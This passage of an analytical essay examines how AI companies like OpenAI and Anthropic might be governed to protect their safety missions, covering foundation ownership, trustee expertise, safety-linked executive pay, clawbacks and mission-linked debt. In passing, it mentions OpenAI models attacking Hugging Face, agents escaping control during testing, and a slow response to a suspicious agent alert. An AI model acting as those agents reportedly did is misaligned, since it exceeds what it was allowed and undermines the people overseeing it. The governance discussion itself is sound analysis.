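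OpenAI fits their pattern less well than Ben & Jerry's does. They concede that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety, and much of the later trial testimony concerned his honesty. The dismissal brought investors close to disaster but did them no visible lasting harm, and within two years OpenAI was worth $500 billion.

Fried and Reiter say OpenAI may have become less safe because Altman returned, most of the directors left, and safety-minded leaders such as Sutskever and Murati later left too. Losing the directors who were willing to confront Altman probably weakened oversight for a time. But Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter demanding his return, and they might have left anyway. It is also hard to say how safe OpenAI would be if the directors had done nothing.

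Fried and Reiter doubt that either breakdown would have happened under ordinary directors who answered to people with money at risk. That is plausible for the licence in Israel but less convincing for OpenAI, because the supermarket chain Market Basket faced a similar revolt without mission guardians.

In both of Fried and Reiter's cases, the guardians lost to people with commercial power, as the usual worry also predicts. If guardians have too much power, investors should be able to remove them, as Anthropic's original design allowed with a large enough majority. But if guardians start fights they are too weak to win, making them easier to remove would only weaken them further. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a removal power makes guardians more likely to do too little.

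### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Charities have controlled some large listed companies for decades without a similar breakdown. A trust that supports a school holds about 80 percent of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. The people in charge of each charity choose their own successors.

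Fried and Reiter argue that neither example should reassure OpenAI's investors, because both charities need the company to make money.

| Company | Controller's purpose | Effect of higher profit on that purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Support a school and its students | Pays for more of it |
| Novo Nordisk | Give the business a stable basis; fund medical research, diabetes hospitals and social causes | Pays for most of it |
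| Ben & Jerry's | Protect the social mission and the brand | Helps fund donations, but may conflict with the mission |
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Increases the Foundation's wealth, but may require dangerous releases |

This difference is real, but OpenAI has moved closer to the Danish model since the Foundation received its 26 percent stake. Fried and Reiter note that the directors now have a reason to protect profit, because they decide how to give the money away. That makes them less likely to harm investors recklessly, but it makes the usual worry, that they will put profit ahead of the mission, more serious.

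Even a charity that needs profit can disagree with other shareholders. In 2002 the trustees of the Hershey school's trust planned to sell control of the Hershey company, and the company's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The town may have benefited, but the trustees' legal duty was to the school. OpenAI's conditions also depend on elected attorneys general, who may face similar pressures.

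### The Danish evidence

Foundation-controlled companies are especially common in Denmark. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report that foundations control a quarter of the country's 100 largest corporations. The directors of these foundations choose their own successors, and their pay does not depend on the company's profits. Agency theory would predict that these companies are wasteful, because nobody at the top gains personally from running them well.

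Foundation-owned companies have done at least as well as others. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used accounts from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those with foundation owners performed slightly better than the rest. A later review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), considers the model financially sustainable but warns that it depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

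Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 foundation-owned Danish companies and found stronger financial performance where the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. OpenAI's two boards, by contrast, consist of nearly the same people. The Danish result concerns profit, so it may not apply to a public mission. Still, people may find it easier to question a plan they haven't approved themselves.

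Foundation-owned companies also tend to survive longer and replace their managers less often, according to *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*. In *Foundation ownership, reputation, and labour*, Børsting and Thomsen (2017) used national labour statistics to check whether these companies deserved their good reputation as employers, and found that they paid more, offered more stable jobs and kept people longer.

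These results are hard to interpret because founders decide which companies to give to foundations. Few would leave a failing business as their legacy, and a company usually has to survive for decades before its founder faces the choice. Some foundations' charters also make the company hard to sell, which would lengthen its life even if a sale made business sense. Staff at foundation-owned companies are better educated on average, which may explain part of their higher pay.

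Danish law also gives employees of larger companies the right to elect about a third of the board. Since the same rule applies to Danish companies with other owners, it can't easily explain the differences between the two groups, but it makes the results harder to apply to American companies.

The Danish results still count against a simple version of the quiet-life theory. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that managers protected from takeovers paid staff more and became less productive. Danish foundations protect managers at least as firmly, and their companies also pay staff more, but without an obvious loss of profit. Perhaps an owner with no personal stake can still supervise managers if it has clear goals and the power to replace them. Such an owner would find it much harder to judge whether managers had benefited humanity.

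### What foundations pay executives

Hansmann and Thomsen describe the directors of the Danish foundations as having no financial interest in profit, but the executives below them may have a substantial one. The research therefore does not establish that executives can run a large, innovative business without strong financial incentives, which would be especially useful for AI companies to know.

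In Danish data for 2010, managers at foundation-owned companies earned more than managers at other companies, but they were also better educated. The comparison covers total pay, which could be high without depending much on profit.

Nguyen and Moursli (2024), in *Foundation-controlled firms and CEO compensation*, give a reason to expect more incentive pay at foundation-controlled companies. A controlling family can spend its share of the profits, so it has a personal reason to watch the managers. A foundation has less reason to watch them closely because it can't spend all of its share this way. In Nguyen and Moursli's model, the foundation makes up for this by designing executives' pay to discipline them. They studied listed Swedish family firms between 2001 and 2014, which are very different from young AI developers, but Novo Nordisk also pays its executives partly in shares.

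The Danish companies may therefore be more like Anthropic than they seem, with controllers who have no financial stake overseeing executives who profit from growth. This arrangement works well when the controllers also want growth, but less well when they want a delay.

### Do guardians know enough?

Weiss raises a different objection, that people without a stake may have better motives but worse judgment. He distinguishes conflict costs, the harm done when decision-makers put their own interests first, from competence costs, the harm done when they make honest mistakes. Removing equity reduces conflict costs but may increase competence costs if it moves decisions from founders who built the technology to part-time outsiders.

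Suppose a company considers releasing 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. A founder recognizes nine of the ten but releases four of those anyway because she would profit. A trustee with no shares blocks every model she thinks is dangerous, but she recognizes only six of the ten and mistakes some safe models for dangerous ones. The third row of the table adds expert staff who report to the trustee.

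| Decision-maker | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Founder with shares | 5 | 0 |
| Trustee without shares | 4 | 15 |
| Trustee with her own expert staff | 2 | 5 |

Without staff, the trustee prevents one more dangerous release than the founder but blocks fifteen safe models. She is the better choice only if a dangerous release does more than fifteen times as much harm as blocking a safe model. That might well be true of a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but is less likely for one that sometimes gives bad tax advice.

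Asking the founder for advice only partly helps the trustee. If she warns that a model is dangerous, the trustee has good reason to believe her, because the warning goes against her financial interest. If she says it is safe, the trustee can't easily tell whether her advice reflects what she knows or what she stands to gain, and may overrule her when she is right.

Weiss thinks founders have the greatest advantage when the main danger is technical, such as people losing control of a weapons system. They have less of an advantage in judging effects on society. His example is a music recommendation system that is simple to understand but might narrow people's tastes and reinforce cultural biases.

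His argument also applies best to young companies that don't yet have a product for outsiders to examine. In a company with thousands of employees, the founders, like outsiders, depend on other people's reports. Insiders can also miss what is happening, as when OpenAI took a week to discover that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

Guardians can narrow the gap by including technical experts, such as Kolter and Christiano at the OpenAI Foundation, and by hiring their own staff. Those staff would need direct access to models, test results and incident reports, since a summary from management could omit the most important evidence. Their pay would also need to be independent of the company's share price, or the people advising the guardians would have a conflict of interest.

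Weiss suggests that professional guardians could serve several companies at once, which would spread the cost of expertise and let them compare how different developers handle the same danger. But a firm that needed to keep its clients might hesitate to block their products, and AI companies might not want the same people examining both their unreleased models and their rivals'.

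## Can pay be designed to support a public mission?

Even a well-informed guardian of the mission has to rely on executives and researchers who own shares. A company could tie part of their pay to safety, or tie less of it to the share price. Similar designs have had some success with pollution, which is easier to measure than the dangers of AI. These pay changes would do little to change the incentives of founders who already hold billions of dollars of stock.

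### Shares that depend on a safety score

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests using performance share units. The company promises shares to an employee but decides how many to deliver only at the end of a set period, typically three years. An AI company could deliver more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents.

Suppose a company awards an executive 100,000 shares at $100 each, worth $10 million. She gets 80,000 of them whatever happens and the other 20,000 only if the company meets a safety target. If the company misses the target, her 80,000 shares will be worth $10 million only if the price reaches $125. She therefore earns more by cutting corners on safety if doing so leaves the share price more than 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

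That looks like a strong safeguard, since the three-month delay in the earlier example lowered the company's value by only 2 percent. But most executives also own shares from earlier years, and these rise with the price too:

Break-even price rise = safety-linked shares ÷ (other shares in the award + shares already owned)

| Value of shares she already owns | Price rise above which missing the target pays |
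|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| $10 million | 11% |
| $90 million | 2% |
| $20.2 billion, like an Anthropic co-founder | 0.01% |

The safety-linked part of an award would have to be worth about $400 million to outweigh a 2 percent change in the share price for one of Anthropic's co-founders. A much smaller amount could matter a good deal to a recent recruit.

The break-even point also falls if the score is unreliable. If a careless executive with no other shares still has an even chance of passing, she loses only a tenth of her award on average, and an 11 percent rise in the share price makes up for it.

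### What happened with environmental and social goals

Many large companies tie part of their executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2023), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined the pay of chief executives at 97 of the largest American companies in 2020. Slightly more than half of the companies used such goals. Only 27.4 percent of those disclosed the goals' weight, and most of these reported between 1.5 and 3 percent. If the rest of an award were shares, a 3.1 percent rise in the share price would make up for losing an ESG portion weighted at 3 percent.

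Bebchuk and Tallarita then asked whether an outsider could check that an executive had earned the money. Checking requires a clear goal, a published result, and enough context to judge whether the goal was difficult. Of the 31 companies that rewarded progress on diversity, only five named a specific goal. Nine companies published results for at least some of their ESG goals, but only the electricity company Exelon met all three requirements. It measured how often its customers lost power and for how long, and compared its targets with those of similar companies.

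Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that ESG goals probably serve executives more than stakeholders, because a board can use a vague goal to justify a bonus it wanted to pay anyway. They also warn that paying executives for measurable results may lead them to neglect results that can't be measured. Their evidence shows that outsiders could not check the goals, not that executives ignored them. But *Amoral Drift* cites later research by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, who found that executives almost always meet their ESG targets, as one would expect if boards set easy ones.

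Other researchers have found effects. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria*, followed S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013, as the share tying pay to social or environmental goals rose from 12 to 37 percent. Companies that adopted these goals later released less toxic pollution, and environmental inventions made up more of their patents. The effects were larger where more of the pay depended on the goals. At the energy company Xcel, for example, safety, employee satisfaction and environmental goals determined 40 percent of the annual bonus in 2013.

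A company that already plans to cut pollution might also tie pay to social or environmental goals, so Flammer and colleagues looked for something outside the company that would lead it to change pay. They used constituency statutes, reasoning that directors would be more willing to adopt such pay goals if the law allowed them to consider stakeholders. The method requires that these laws reduced pollution only by changing pay, but they also left directors free to cut pollution directly.

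Studies disagree about the effect of linking pay to climate goals. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford review, cites a 2023 study by Kadach, Ormazabal and Reichelstein in which emissions fell after companies made this link, with no detectable effect on operating performance or the share price. Loaiza and Probst found that linking pay to climate goals had little effect.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's findings conflict less with Flammer and colleagues' than they first appear to. American factories must report their toxic releases to the government, so the public can see whether pollution has fallen even if a company says little about its bonuses. Pay goals of this kind were also most common in industries such as mining, where the harm is large and obvious. An AI company's progress on safety has no comparable public measure.

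An essay in ProMarket argues that how a company changes its financial incentives matters as much as whether it adopts ESG goals. The break-even formula supports this. If an executive owns no other shares and her award is half fixed cash, 20 percent safety-linked shares and 30 percent ordinary shares, the share price would have to rise 67 percent to make up for missing the safety target.

### Microsoft's security bonus

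Microsoft has tied senior leaders' pay to cybersecurity, a concern similar to AI safety. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials, and a federal review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft. The company's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity from the next financial year.

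Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the company's security failures. The board roughly halved it, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63 percent to $79.1 million, mainly because of his stock awards. The cut was a public admission of responsibility, but it reduced his total pay by only about 7 percent from what he would otherwise have received. Even with the bonus linked to security, most of a Microsoft executive's pay still depends on the share price.

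No company that mainly develops AI is publicly known to tie its executives' pay to the safety of its models. Anthropic's 2026 awards to its top executives depend on their continued service and on the registration of its public offering taking effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. The company said it uses equity to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. This conventional explanation covers only one of the three interests that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance.

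Some companies in other industries have started to reward executives for making more use of AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reviewed the 2026 filings of about 2,500 companies and found that 58 had included AI in executive incentives. The clothing company Ralph Lauren planned to replace citizenship and sustainability measures with AI measures, according to *AI as a Performance Metric*, on the same forum.

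### Who would score an AI company's safety?

Scoring safety by counting accidents, the obvious method, gives staff a reason not to look for them. If bonuses at OpenAI had depended on how often the company lost control of agents during testing, every employee who recorded an incident would have cost colleagues money. The medical device companies that were slow to recall products show how large owners might respond to such a score.

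A company could follow Exelon and measure something narrower, such as how quickly staff shut down a suspicious agent. OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour response to an alert in September 2026 would have scored badly. A bonus based on response times would be easy to check, but it would direct attention to dangers that trigger an alert, and the worst dangers might not trigger one.

Some harm will appear only after employees have received their shares. *Amoral Drift* points out that a company can discover biased output or a copyright violation fairly soon and adjust pay to match. A researcher whose work contributes to a dangerous system ten years later will have collected her three-year award long before then. The faster AI develops, the less this matters, because more of the harm will appear within the three years.

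Whoever sets the safety score would control a great deal of money. If Anthropic gave each of its 5,300 employees $1.5 million of shares a year, the average at OpenAI in 2025, and made a fifth of each award depend on safety, the scorer would decide whether employees received about $1.6 billion a year.

A board's compensation committee would normally make this decision. Anthropic's is chaired by Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, so he should know more about safety than most people who set executive pay. But from 2027 Anthropic will give each outside director $325,000 of stock a year on top of $100,000 in cash, Financial Express reports. The directors making the decision would therefore gain from a higher share price.

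*Amoral Drift* favors an outside referee like Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and their chair receives a fixed fee, so they could score safety when setting pay without affecting their own wealth. But a low score would cost thousands of employees money, and those employees' votes could help the founders end the trust. Power over pay might give the trustees more influence, but it would also give staff a personal reason to want them removed.

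### Making people hold their shares for longer

A company can keep awards the same size but make people wait longer to sell their shares. An executive who must keep her shares for ten years can't profit from a dangerous release by selling before the danger is known. The best evidence for this approach is Flammer and Bansal's comparison of close shareholder votes on long-term pay, in which adopting it led to more research and better treatment of employees.

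Anthropic's awards vest much sooner. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei received 1,717,000 restricted stock units in June 2025, with a twelfth due to vest the following February and the rest in quarterly instalments. All of them would therefore vest within about three and a half years of the grant. The options he received at the same time vested monthly and had fully vested by the end of the year.

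A company that wants its employees to think further ahead should extend the holding period rather than the vesting period. If vesting takes ten years, a researcher who resigns in the third year over an unsafe model forfeits most of her equity, so she has a strong reason to stay quiet. If her shares vest on the usual schedule but she can't sell them until the tenth year, she can leave with her vested shares and will still lose money if the model causes a disaster that hurts the company. She would need to sell some shares at vesting to pay her tax.

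*Amoral Drift* describes vesting periods much longer than three years as impractical because recruits would not accept them. A holding period would have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a recruit values a share that she can't sell for ten years at 60 percent of its market price, the company has to offer her about $1.7 million of stock to match a rival's $1 million. She then gains more from a rise in the share price, which partly defeats the purpose of the holding period.

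Long holding periods also do nothing about harm that falls on outsiders and leaves the company's value intact.

### Taking pay back after harm

A company can deal with that harm by reserving the right to take back pay, often called a clawback. The right can apply when other people are injured, even if the share price never falls. In 2016 and 2017 the board of the bank Wells Fargo took back more than $130 million from two senior executives because employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts customers had not asked for. A board can therefore recover large sums when it wants to, but Wells Fargo's board acted only after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal had become public. By then the bank had been dismissing employees over the practice for years.

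Companies listed on the Nasdaq, including Anthropic, must already recover incentive pay that executives received based on incorrect figures if the companies have to correct their accounts. The rule would not apply if a company with accurate accounts released a model that helped someone start an epidemic.

Recovering pay is a weak deterrent if executives doubt that anyone will trace the harm to them. Suppose an executive expects to make $10 million from releasing a model early and sees a 10 percent chance of having to return it. Her expected loss is $1 million, so the release is still worth $9 million to her. By the time the company tries to recover the money, she may have spent it or given it away.

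A company can also use the right to recover pay to deter criticism. Under OpenAI's old exit agreements, former employees who criticized the company risked losing their vested equity. A safer rule would apply only to senior leaders, cover only specified conduct, and leave the decision to people those leaders can't dismiss.

### Can AI companies afford to pay in cash?

Paying employees in cash instead of equity removes the incentive that equity creates. An engineer with a fixed salary and no shares loses nothing directly when her company delays a model, and she doesn't share in the profit if a gamble succeeds.

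Young companies rarely have enough cash, but equity lets them promise large sums that they will owe only if they succeed. When Krishna Rao joined Anthropic as chief financial officer in 2024, the company granted him options on 14 million shares at $1.30 each. At November's offering price of $83, the grant would be worth more than $1.1 billion, an amount nobody would have offered him in cash in 2024.

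Anthropic is no longer so short of money. In June 2026, it still had $23.7 billion of restricted stock expense to record over an average of about 2.1 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is roughly $11 billion a year, or a sixth of its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Replacing similar awards with cash would be expensive for a company with such large computing bills, but it might be possible. Cash awards would not change the incentives of people who already own shares.

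Competition for engineers makes it harder to switch from stock to cash. Anthropic competes with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for engineers and has advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, Fortune (2026) reports. To match the $1.5 million of stock that the average OpenAI employee received in 2025, Anthropic would have to pay such an engineer up to $1.9 million a year in cash. *From Code to Compensation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that competitors also offer large signing awards with unusual vesting schedules. Even if offered cash equal to the stock's current value, a recruit who expects AI companies to keep growing quickly would prefer the stock, because its value could rise tenfold.

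Some people will turn down a better offer because they believe in their employer's mission. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told the Big Technology podcast that many Anthropic employees had rejected very large offers from Meta, and that Anthropic had refused to match the offers individually. But those employees held Anthropic stock that was rising fast, so their refusals don't show that they would have stayed for a salary alone.

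Rivals' offers make it difficult to pay everyone in cash, but a company could start with the people whose judgment matters most, the staff who decide whether a model is dangerous. Paying 300 safety researchers $1.9 million each in cash would cost $570 million a year, which Anthropic or OpenAI could afford. Those researchers would still work with colleagues who wanted to release the model, and the company would have to keep their careers from depending on executives with shares.

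### Leaders who hold no equity

A chief executive without shares has no direct financial reason to oppose a delay, and paying one person differently costs the company very little. The evidence from Danish foundations doesn't settle whether this works, because it concerns the people who supervise executives rather than executives themselves.

Sam Altman is the closest example in AI of a leader with no financial stake in his company's growth. He has led OpenAI without owning its equity, yet he oversaw its turn to commercial products. A leader without equity may still want growth for power or fame, or out of sincere belief in the technology. A ban on equity would also need to cover a leader's investments in the company's suppliers and customers, such as those Altman holds.

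A chief executive without equity still depends on people who own shares. If she ordered a long delay, thousands of employees would lose money while she lost none, and some might question her right to decide. The independent directors who dismissed Altman had no equity either, but that gave them no influence over staff who did.

### Debt that makes dropping the mission expensive

Legal scholars have proposed loans that would cost shareholders money if a company abandoned its mission. The company could use the borrowed money to pay staff in cash. Dorothy Lund has proposed a corporate social responsibility bond, which the company repays only if it fails to meet its social goals. Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean have proposed flexible low-yield (FLY) paper, a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission.

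Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion before its debts and would be worth $110 billion if it dropped its mission. It has borrowed $10 billion, and its FLY paper would turn into a quarter of the company's shares. Leaving out interest, its existing shareholders' stakes would be worth:

| How it borrowed $10 billion | Mission kept | Mission dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loan | $90 billion | $100 billion |
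| Social responsibility bond | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| FLY paper | $90 billion | $82.5 billion |

If the company has an ordinary loan, an executive who owns 1 percent of the existing shares gains $100 million by dropping the mission. She gains nothing under the bond and loses $75 million under the FLY paper. Unlike a safety bonus, the penalty grows with the number of shares she owns, so it affects founders too. But if dropping the mission made the company worth $150 billion, shareholders would gain under either instrument.

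Few investors are likely to buy the social responsibility bond. It isn't repaid if the company behaves well, so buying it amounts to a donation. *Amoral Drift* predicts that such buyers would provide too little money to fund an AI company, particularly a private one that can't sell securities to the general public. Anthropic can now do so, but most of its new shareholders presumably want a return.

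FLY paper might attract investors who care only about profit. In the example, the lender's $10 billion would become shares worth $27.5 billion if the company dropped its mission. A lender who expected that to happen would gladly accept low interest, and might even encourage the company to drop its mission.

The contract would also have to define when a company has abandoned its mission, which could be as difficult as scoring its safety. Under such a contract, critics might have demanded immediate conversion when Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to pause in February 2026, and its executives could have replied that they were still pursuing the same mission in a better way.
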